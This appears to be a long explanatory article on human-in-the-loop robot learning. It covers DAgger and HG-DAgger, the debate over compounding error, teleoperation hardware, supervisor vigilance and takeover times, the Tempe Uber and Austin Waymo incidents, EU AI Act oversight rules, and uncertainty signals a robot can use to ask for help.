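# Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning: When and How Robots Should Defer to Human Intervention

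## How robots learn from people, and why they need help after training

In human-in-the-loop robot learning, a robot trains with a person who can take control, answer questions or stop it. Most methods start from recordings of people doing a task, then involve a person again during the robot's own attempts, because recordings of good performance contain few examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

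Suppose a robot arm has learned from such recordings to thread a ring over a peg. It carries the ring across the table correctly but lowers it a few degrees off level, and one edge catches on the peg. None of the recordings shows a caught ring. The arm keeps pressing down, the ring slides in the gripper, and each further movement makes the problem worse. The person watching takes over with a controller, lifts, levels and lines up the ring, then lets go, and the arm finishes the job. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes the same kind of exchange with a gear that sticks during insertion. The supervisor takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that sets position and orientation together, and control returns to the robot once the supervisor stops moving the knob.

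A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles) to what it does next. A rollout is one attempt at the task with the policy in control. An intervention is a period in which a person takes control, and the person's actions during it are called corrections when they serve as training data.

In imitation learning, the policy learns from examples of someone doing the task. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. The robot gets no further help during practice. The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot while a computer stores the motion and the sensor readings. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, mention joysticks and video-game controllers.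 *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) used a smartphone, and the robot arm copied the phone's movements. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses a leader arm that the operator moves by hand and a follower arm that tracks it.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual reasons for preferring imitation. Showing a robot how to grasp is simple, while writing a reward that produces grasping can be hard, and imitation requires no exploration. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that attempts on a physical robot use up time, equipment and energy, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which its plan cannot continue.

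Many of the largest robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, one of the models that Gao and colleagues review, combines two pretrained image encoders, one that links pictures to words and one that captures finer spatial detail. Such models have broad knowledge of objects, but recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it. VLAs learn their movements largely from demonstrations, so they share the weakness of cloned policies.

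### Why a cloned policy drifts

In the ring example, the policy makes a small error that puts the ring in a position the demonstrator, who made no such error, never recorded. The training data didn't determine what the policy should do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong than the last, and it moves the ring even further from the recorded positions. Researchers call the change in the states the robot encounters covariate shift, and the way the errors build up compounding error.

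A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each wrong action costs at most 1, and ε is the cloned policy's average error rate in states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in such states, so its chance of making a mistake at some point in the task is at most Tε. After that, ε no longer bounds its error rate, and in the worst case every remaining step is also wrong, for a cost of up to T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite earlier work by Ross and Bagnell showing that the cloned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and that in some problems the excess does grow with the square of T.

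With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a task of T = 100 steps, the bound is 10, and the maximum possible cost is 100. A classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated photographs. The bound assumes that mistakes are concentrated in the first steps, where they do the most harm. If they are spread evenly over the task, the same reasoning gives about 5.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes a trained policy's first mistakes to imperfect demonstrations and to a network too limited to reproduce the expert's decisions. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) adds a shortage of demonstrations, imperfect optimisation and sensors that miss relevant information. Mistakes can also arise when the setting changes after training. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated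 Experts* (2026), a policy trained on 120 teleoperated demonstrations inserted a pipe with 93.3 per cent success under its training conditions. On a second robot, success on the full task dropped to 10 per cent, and most attempts reached only partial alignment. This is consistent with the known sensitivity of policies to small differences in calibration and setup. Collecting fifty more demonstrations on the second robot took only about 15 minutes.

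### DAgger: asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

If the problem is that the data lack the states the robot's errors lead to, the obvious fix is to collect data in those states. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. An expert performs the task, and the computer fits a first policy to the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
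2. That policy runs on the robot. The ring catches, and the camera records the caught ring.
3. For every state that the rollout visited, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there. For the caught ring this is to lift and level.
4. The computer adds the newly labelled states to all the earlier data and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

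Step 2 can optionally mix the expert's control with the policy's. At each moment, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. The first policies are poor and reach states that no later policy will visit, so giving the expert some control reduces the time wasted in those states.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost no higher than the expert's plus uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here u is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1 and the numbers above, uTε is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain. DAgger's ε measures errors in the states that the learners visit during training, including those with caught rings, and those states may be harder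 to get right. The constant may also be larger than 0.1. If the expert can level a caught ring in a few steps, u is small. If the ring rolls off the table and nobody can bring it back, u approaches T and the bound is again T²ε.

The first experiments with DAgger used video games. In a kart-racing game, a person labeled images with the correct steering. The track floats in space, and the kart can fall off at any point. Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. After 20 rounds, the policy from an earlier iterative method, SMILe, still fell about twice per lap. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how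 to get unstuck. DAgger reached such positions in its own rollouts and collected labels for them. However, both results used simple linear policies, and the Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so its 5,000 labels per round required only computing time.

### From labelling to taking over

Step 3 is difficult for a human expert. Someone who labels a rollout afterwards must say how far to tilt the ring at a given instant without seeing what the tilt would have done. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, observe that people steer by feedback, and that experts receive none when the robot doesn't execute the actions they choose. Switching control randomly between the expert and the learned policy, as the refinement with β does, also causes problems, because the person feels the robot respond late or only in part and tends to overcorrect.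 Kelly and colleagues compare this to the oscillations that a pilot can set off while trying to steady an aircraft, and they note that switching between two controllers can make the whole system unstable even if each is stable alone.

In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people each trained a robot to separate one object from a cluster on a table, once by teleoperated demonstration and once by labelling the robot's rollouts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those trained on labels 40 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The labels were often inconsistent. The study was small and compared labelling only with plain demonstration, so it cannot show that taking control during a rollout works better. It does show that DAgger's theoretical advantage over plain demonstration can disappear when the expert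 is a person.

HG-DAgger, the algorithm of Kelly and colleagues, has a person take control of the robot instead of labelling data. The person watches the rollout, takes over when the state looks unsafe, and keeps uninterrupted control until the robot is safe again. Only the person's actions from that period enter the training data. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still gives the same reason for preferring this scheme, that constant switching makes it difficult for experts to correct the system.

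When an operator takes over, the motor command jumps from the policy's value to the operator's. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which corrects VLAs for robot hands, tested this with a drill and a bread clip. Operators took over three times in each trial, and with direct switching the hand often dropped the tool or released the drill's trigger. *AutoIntervene* avoids a jump in the arm by sending the policy's commands to both the leader and the follower, so the leader is already in the right position when the operator takes over.

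The gate is the rule that decides whether the policy or a person is in control at a given moment. In human-gated systems such as HG-DAgger, a person makes that decision and so must watch continuously. In robot-gated systems, the robot uses a computed criterion to decide when to ask for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *ThriftyDAgger* and argue that human gating cannot scale to a few people supervising many robots.

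### The dispute over compounding error

The bound T²ε is the worst case for a policy fitted by minimising the number of wrong predictions. Foster and colleagues asked whether this worst case came from cloning itself or from that way of fitting. They fitted the policy with the logarithmic loss instead, which is also used to train language models and penalises a policy more when it gives less probability to the expert's actions.

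Their argument treats each demonstration as a whole. If the expert and the learner start from the same state, they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's, which removes the step where the old analysis multiplied errors. The reward lost is at most the total available reward R times that chance. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces the chance at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations n, not on their length. For a deterministic expert, the cloned policy falls short by at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a task scored as success or failure (R = 1), with a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall under 0.1, whether the task takes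 100 steps or 10,000.

When reward accumulates at every step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for every method, including interactive ones. So without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method beats cloning in every case.

This result assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the expert, that the steps of the task share parameters (as they do when one network handles them all), and that the expert is deterministic. The second assumption nearly always holds in practice. The third is doubtful for people, who seldom thread a ring the same way twice, and if the expert randomises, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even when the learner can interact with the expert. The first is the most fragile, because a demonstrator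 sees the scene directly while the policy receives a few camera images, and training cannot recover what the images omit. Foster and colleagues made the first assumption true by design in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, and the imitator's shortfall on a simulated walking task then stayed flat as the task grew longer. They still expect interaction to help in practice, and they construct cases in which it helps enormously. For instance, when the expert's first move is too complicated to copy but the resulting mistake is easy to repair, learning the repair takes far less data.

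Earlier work pointed to the first assumption. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that labelling the states the robot itself reached worked better than demonstration when the policy was a linear classifier, but the two methods performed equally well when it was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) varied the same factor directly by making the learner's network smaller than an expert network of width 64. As the learner shrank, a method that combined expert queries along the learner's own path with a value function (an estimate of how well the task will go from a given situation) outperformed methods that used only one of the two.

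Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) raise a separate objection in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They point out that the analysis of Foster and colleagues, like the classical one before it, requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A program can do that when choosing a chess move, but a motor command is a real number, and a policy that comes within a thousandth of the expert's value still differs from it at every step. Since such errors are always present, what matters is whether the physical system damps or amplifies them.

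Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Their main theorem shows that, even in these tasks, every learner that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in all states, can suffer an execution error at least proportional to 1.05^T times the training error, up to a cap. At T = 100 that factor is about 131. The proof gives the learner two candidate pairs of system and expert, with too little data to tell them apart. Each expert stabilises its own system and destabilises the other, so a policy that imitates the demonstrations well may still make the true system diverge. In a simulation of such a task, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, and sending no command did better over time than any learned policy.

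Simchowitz and colleagues' bound does not hold if the policy commits to a chunk of several actions without looking at new observations, or if it is a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by a random process that differs from state to state. It also does not hold if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove guarantees for two of these cases. Chunking keeps the policy stable if the system is stable when left alone, and injecting noise while the expert demonstrates produces examples of recovery in the directions where errors grow fastest. Neither method needs a person after training.

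But the same paper by Simchowitz and colleagues shows that if the physical system may be unstable, no method that only observes expert trajectories can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses. A ring that slides further the harder the arm presses may well be such a system. The theorem concerns specially constructed worst cases and does not predict failure rates for any real robot, just as the bound of Foster and colleagues does not certify one. Together, the two results support a narrower case for human help than the T² argument did. Better policies and richer demonstrations can remove much of the drift without anyone standing by. Help during the robot's own attempts remains most valuable where the policy cannot reproduce the expert, where errors compound, or where the robot meets conditions missing from the demonstrations.

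### Supervision before learning

Human supervision of robots is older than robot learning. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who operated distant manipulators over a delayed link. The work was very slow because the operator had to wait to see the result of each movement. Under the arrangement they called supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer at the far end handles the rapid feedback. Sheridan and William Verplank later described ten levels for dividing the work, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes modern versions of supervisory control, including one in a shopping mall where a single operator monitored several robots as they talked with passers-by, taking direct control only in rare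 cases, such as when a robot could not handle a question. In these systems an intervention solves the immediate problem, but a learning robot can also use it as training data, so that the same problem need not come up again.

That possibility raises questions that supervisory control did not have to answer. A person or an algorithm must decide when control passes, based on a signal such as the sight of a tilted ring or a computed estimate that the attempt will fail. The designer must then choose what the policy should learn from the correction, since both the person's actions and the moment they stepped in carry information. Watching, switching and correcting all take working hours, and reducing requests for help saves no time if the requests come too late. Finally, DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert's ability to undo mistakes, so the designer also needs a way to protect the robot and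 the people near it while it is still learning which mistakes nobody can undo.

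## When a person watches and decides to take over

In human-gated learning, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. Kelly and colleagues tested one such algorithm, HG-DAgger, on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road without hitting them or leaving the road. The obstacles stood about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, along with its distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane, and returned a steering angle and a speed.

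1. A driver steers through the course while a computer records 10,000 actions, and behaviour cloning fits a first policy to them.
2. The policy drives and the person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car is getting into an unsafe position, he or she turns the steering wheel, which takes control from the policy.
4. The person steers back to a safe position, and the computer stores each observation together with the person's action.
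5. The person presses a button and the policy resumes.
6. Once the person has supplied about 2,000 new actions, the computer adds them to all the earlier data and trains the next policy.

Kelly and colleagues ran five rounds of steps 2 to 6. They collected fewer corrections in the last round because by then the policy could mostly avoid trouble without help.

The action at time t is g(x)·π_H(x) + (1 − g(x))·π_N(o), where π_H is the human, π_N is the learned policy, and g is the gate, which equals 1 when the person considers the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The training data include only the moments when g = 1. The person acts on the full state x, while the policy receives only the observation o, so a driver may react to something the policy cannot detect. The gate is also the driver's unwritten judgment, so it may differ between two drivers, or for the same driver at different times.

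On the real car, the policies trained by cloning and by DAgger each drove about a kilometre. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, while the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once. The HG-DAgger policy did neither, and its steering was closer to the human driver's. These counts are small, and a policy that averages one collision per kilometre would still finish a one-kilometre test without a collision more than a third of the time. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing. The simulated experiments allowed more runs, and in them HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more of the control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that sharing control in this way made the drivers' labels worse.

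The policy was an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task, and Kelly and colleagues measured the spread of the networks' outputs, which they call doubt. They also recorded the doubt each time the driver took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these records as a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about once every 1.6 kilometres when a run began in a state below the threshold, and about once every 130 metres when the run began above it. The timing of the driver's interventions therefore helped show where the policy was likely to fail, and a robot could later use that information to decide for itself when to ask for help.

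### Hardware for the handover

A car is easy to take over, because the driver and the policy both control steering and speed, and the driver can step in by turning the wheel. A robot with two arms on a moving base is much harder. In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) built such a robot for interactive learning. It has 20 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 20 independent ways.

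A hand-held controller that sends changes in position lets an operator start from any pose, but it conveys no forces and doesn't show when a joint is near its limit. A leader arm solves both problems, but an ordinary one stays where the operator left it while the policy moves the robot, so the robot lurches to match the leader arm's pose when the operator takes over.

Wu and colleagues solved this by putting motors in the leader as well and connecting the two arms in both directions. For each joint, the robot's motor applies the torque

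K_p(θ_L − θ_F) + K_d(ω_L − ω_F),

where θ is the joint's angle, ω is its speed, L stands for the leader, F for the follower (the robot), and K_p and K_d set how strongly the motor responds. The leader's motor applies

αK_p(θ_F − θ_L) + βK_d(ω_F − ω_L).

The two arms pull on each other as though a spring and a damper joined them. Suppose the robot's hand meets a table and its elbow stops 5 degrees short of the leader's. The robot's motor pushes towards the leader's position with a torque proportional to those 5 degrees, and the leader's motor pushes back on the operator with α times that torque. If α is 0.2, the operator feels enough resistance to notice the table without having to push hard against it.

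While the policy is in control, the operator's device follows the robot's movements, and its motors are set stiff to keep the two positions close. When the operator takes over, the motors soften so that guiding the robot isn't tiring, and they support the device's weight. Buttons on the handles save the data and reset the robot.

Wu and colleagues compared policies trained on demonstrations alone with policies trained partly on corrections. Each method received the same number of trajectories, though a trajectory with corrections takes less human effort because the policy performs part of it. In one task, the robot picked up aluminium bars and put them in a bin. After 36 trajectories, the policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 66.7 per cent of tests, and the best policy trained with corrections succeeded in about 78 per cent. The tests covered 18 fixed positions, so the difference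 was two positions. In a harder task, in which the robot also had to drive to the bin, the gap was wider after 20 trajectories, with success rates of 58.3 per cent for demonstrations alone and 91.7 per cent with corrections.

The longest task took place in a toy kitchen. The robot had to open a sprung cabinet door, take out a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the correct dial on the stove. A policy cloned from 45 demonstrations never completed the sequence. With the same number of trajectories, some of them corrected rollouts, the interactive policy completed it 30 per cent of the time, and a person had to control the robot for only 52 per cent of the steps. The interactive policy was still far from reliable, and some of the improvement may come from something other than the corrections. In the driving task, Wu and colleagues observed that operators learned where the policy failed and deliberately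 started new attempts from those positions.

In these experiments, retraining from scratch on all the data, including the corrections, produced the best policies. Continuing to train the same network as new data arrived usually worked less well. The system still needs a skilled operator to watch throughout, which Wu and colleagues list as an obstacle to wide use.

### Whether the person notices in time

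Good hardware shortens the handover, but it doesn't help a person who hasn't noticed the problem. Kelly and colleagues write in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. The simulated experiments of Wu and colleagues could not test how quickly a person does this, because a trained policy took the human's place. The policy compared its own action with the learner's at every step, without the lapses in attention a person can have, and took over whenever the two differed by more than a set amount.

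*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, explains why people can struggle to take over from an automatic system. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, often with little support. These are mostly monitoring the system and, when it goes wrong, either calling someone more experienced or taking over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of the process to diagnose the fault. Operators develop both through practice, which automation takes away. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture.

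Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge cites this finding, from 1950 experiments on vigilance, in a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, an article with the same title as her paper, Strauch (2017) concluded that the issues she raised remained unresolved more than three decades later, despite all the research her paper had inspired.

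This matters for HG-DAgger because the supervisor's job changes as the policy improves. In the first round the policy fails often, and the supervisor has plenty to do. By the last round failures are rare, and the supervisor is watching a screen where very little happens, so the next failure is harder to catch.

Even an alert person needs time to act. The best measurements come from studies of automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from when a warning sounds or a dangerous event begins to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest coming from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

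Much of this variation has to do with how much time drivers had. Drivers with more time took longer, probably because they used it to check mirrors and settle into position, so a long takeover time is not always a sign of danger. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds in studies that directly compared drivers with and without one. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. A warning shortened the response by about 0.6 seconds, and a sound or vibration worked much better than a visual signal alone, although only a few studies compared these directly. Supervisors in human-gated learning usually receive no warning.

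A car travelling at 45 miles per hour (20.1 metres per second) covers about 55 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver does anything. Hard braking at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity takes another 22 metres, for a total of 77. If the driver is holding a phone, the extra 1.33 seconds add about 27 metres. A robot hand moving at a modest 0.25 metres per second travels 68 centimetres in 2.72 seconds, more than enough to push a cup off a table.

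These figures are rough guides at best. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and a person who holds a robot's controls and expects trouble may react faster. But many studies excluded participants who never responded, so the averages are probably somewhat too low. Zhang and colleagues also point out that accidents come from the slowest responses rather than the average one. Their averages therefore can't establish how much time is safe.

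### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take control if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator.

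| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects her; the label changes to unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
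| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label changes to bicycle, in the car's path; the system begins a one-second pause in braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
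| 0.02 | The operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it often predicted that she was standing still.

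By the time the system computed that a collision was coming, it could avoid it only by braking harder than its designers allowed. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During the pause the system relied on the operator to take control, but it didn't alert her when the pause began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Even after the pause, the system would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

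The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, placed near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. When the car came out of a curve onto the straight, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact, and a driver looking ahead could see the woman. Braking needed 22 metres, which left about 2.6 seconds to react. A driver who took 2.25 seconds, which is typical of urgent situations in the meta-analysis, would have stopped in time, while one who took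 2.72 seconds would still have been moving at about 15 miles per hour at impact. Uber told its operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster than drivers in the studies, who had both hands off the wheel.

NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. Although she was breaking company rules, the investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less well than they should, usually because it seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The investigators also cited evidence of complacency from aviation, air traffic control and the grounding of a passenger ship. Because people are worse at detecting rare failures, a more reliable system can have a less attentive supervisor.

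On this view, Uber should have expected inattention and planned for it. The NTSB found that the company had done little to prepare. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, which removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator more to do. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. Later simulations and track tests suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

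When testing resumed in December 2018, the driver still had to watch the road, but Uber had put the second operator back and reactivated Volvo's systems. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system immediately alerted the operator in the vehicle and sent a report to the supervisor who reviewed the recordings. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed, and eventually removed the pause in braking.

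### Early, late and mistaken interventions

Inattentive supervisors cause the longest delays in intervention, but smaller timing errors also matter because in HG-DAgger the moment of takeover determines which data the policy learns from.

When a car starts drifting towards the edge of the road, a driver who takes over after half a second records a gentle correction. If the policy would have straightened the car a moment later, the takeover wastes the driver's time and adds data on a situation the policy could already handle, and nobody finds out that it could have recovered. A driver who waits until the wheels reach the edge records a sharp swerve back to the lane. The small earlier steering change that would have prevented this is missing from the data, because HG-DAgger stores no labels while the policy is in control. The policy may then learn to steer back from the edge without learning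 to stay away from it.

The timing also affects the doubt threshold. If doubt rises as the car moves into unfamiliar positions, drivers who habitually wait will take over at higher levels of doubt, which raises the threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused the method to classify dangerous parts of the road as safe, while lowering it made the method too cautious. A safety estimate learned from one person's interventions therefore depends on when that person tends to intervene.

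Sometimes the intervention goes wrong. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them caused by other vehicles hitting the test car. In one incident, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may well have avoided something worse, but if those actions went into a training set with no further information, they would serve as an example of how to drive. A fast takeover is also not necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues note that in several studies, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Methods that allow for imperfect corrections are discussed later, with reinforcement learning.

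A person can also give a robot the wrong answer when there is no emergency and the robot has asked for help. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car asked a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

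Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The car had at first responded correctly, stopping before any other vehicle did and checking with a person. Deferring to that person replaced a safe action with an illegal one. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unknown whether the assistant misread the image, answered too quickly or had a poor view. The case is one of several in Austin since the start of the 2025–26 school year, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. NTSB has confirmed a wrong answer by an assistant only for the 12 January incident. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, so the problem did not begin with that answer.

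Designers who build a gate that hands every hard case to a person assume that the person's answer is better than the robot's. It usually is, but the Austin car had no way to check the answer it got. Its cameras were pointed at the bus, and its provisional judgement had been good enough to make it stop. A more cautious design could have had the car ask a second person, or wait until the bus moved off, when a "No" conflicted with its own evidence.

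### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law now addresses some of these problems. Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Whether Article 14 applies to a particular robot, and from what date, depends on how the Act classifies the robot and on a timetable that lawmakers amended in 2026.

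The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, and interpret the output correctly. He or she must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The Tempe car would have met some of these requirements. The operator could disengage the system at any moment by turning the wheel, and her training had covered hazards such as pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies even to people who are trying hard. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to check that the overseer is actually watching. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sends a report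 to a supervisor when the driver looks away.

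## How a robot detects that it needs help

A robot-gated system needs a score that the robot can compute without a person's input and that rises early enough before a failure for someone to act. False alarms waste the supervisor's time. A missed failure can be worse than in human-gated learning because nobody is watching.

### Predicting the difference from the human's action

One natural score for whether a robot needs help is the distance between its policy's next action and the one a person would take. That distance is unknown while the policy is in control, but a second network can learn to predict whether it is large. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, an algorithm that does this for a simulated racing car that steers from camera images.

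The second network is a classifier that should label a state safe when ‖π(o) − π*(o)‖² ≤ τ, where π(o) is the policy's action for the observation o, π*(o) is the reference driver's action, and τ is a threshold. For example, suppose steering commands run from −1 to 1, τ is 0.008, and the policy steers straight ahead, at 0. The state counts as safe if the reference driver would have steered at 0.05, since the squared difference is 0.0025, but unsafe if the driver would have steered at 0.1, since the squared difference is then 0.01.

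1. The reference driver drives. The computer fits the policy to the recordings, then fits the classifier to recorded states, where it can calculate the true difference.
2. The policy drives. At each step the classifier predicts from the camera image whether the state is safe, and the reference driver takes over when it is not.
3. The computer keeps only the states that the classifier marked unsafe, with the reference driver's actions, and adds them to the earlier data.
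4. The computer retrains both networks, and the process repeats from step 2.

Unlike DAgger, SafeDAgger needs labels only for the states the classifier marks. In the simulator it used far fewer labels than DAgger, and its policy drove more laps without a crash. Zhang and Cho suspect that the selection helped because it concentrated training on states that the current policy handled badly. Their reference driver was a program that could read the simulator's full state, so the experiment did not measure human effort.

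Zhang and Cho argue that the classifier's task is easier than the policy's, since it may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. The signal is limited because the size of a difference is a poor guide to its consequences. Hoque and colleagues point out that a gripper moving through free space can stray far from the person's path without harm, while the same deviation during a grasp loses the object. A single threshold will therefore be too strict in free space or too lax during a grasp.

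### Disagreement among several policies

Kelly and colleagues measure doubt by how much the outputs of several networks trained on the same task differ, which doesn't require predicting what a person would do. The networks agree on the right action where the demonstrations determine it, but elsewhere they extrapolate from different starting weights and give different answers.

Suppose five networks propose how far to tilt the ring. When it hangs level above the peg, they propose 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0 degrees, and the variance is 0.4. When one edge has caught, they propose −8, 5, 0, 12 and 1 degrees, and the variance is 42.8. The average is 1 degree in the first case and 2 degrees in the second, so the average alone would not reveal the problem.

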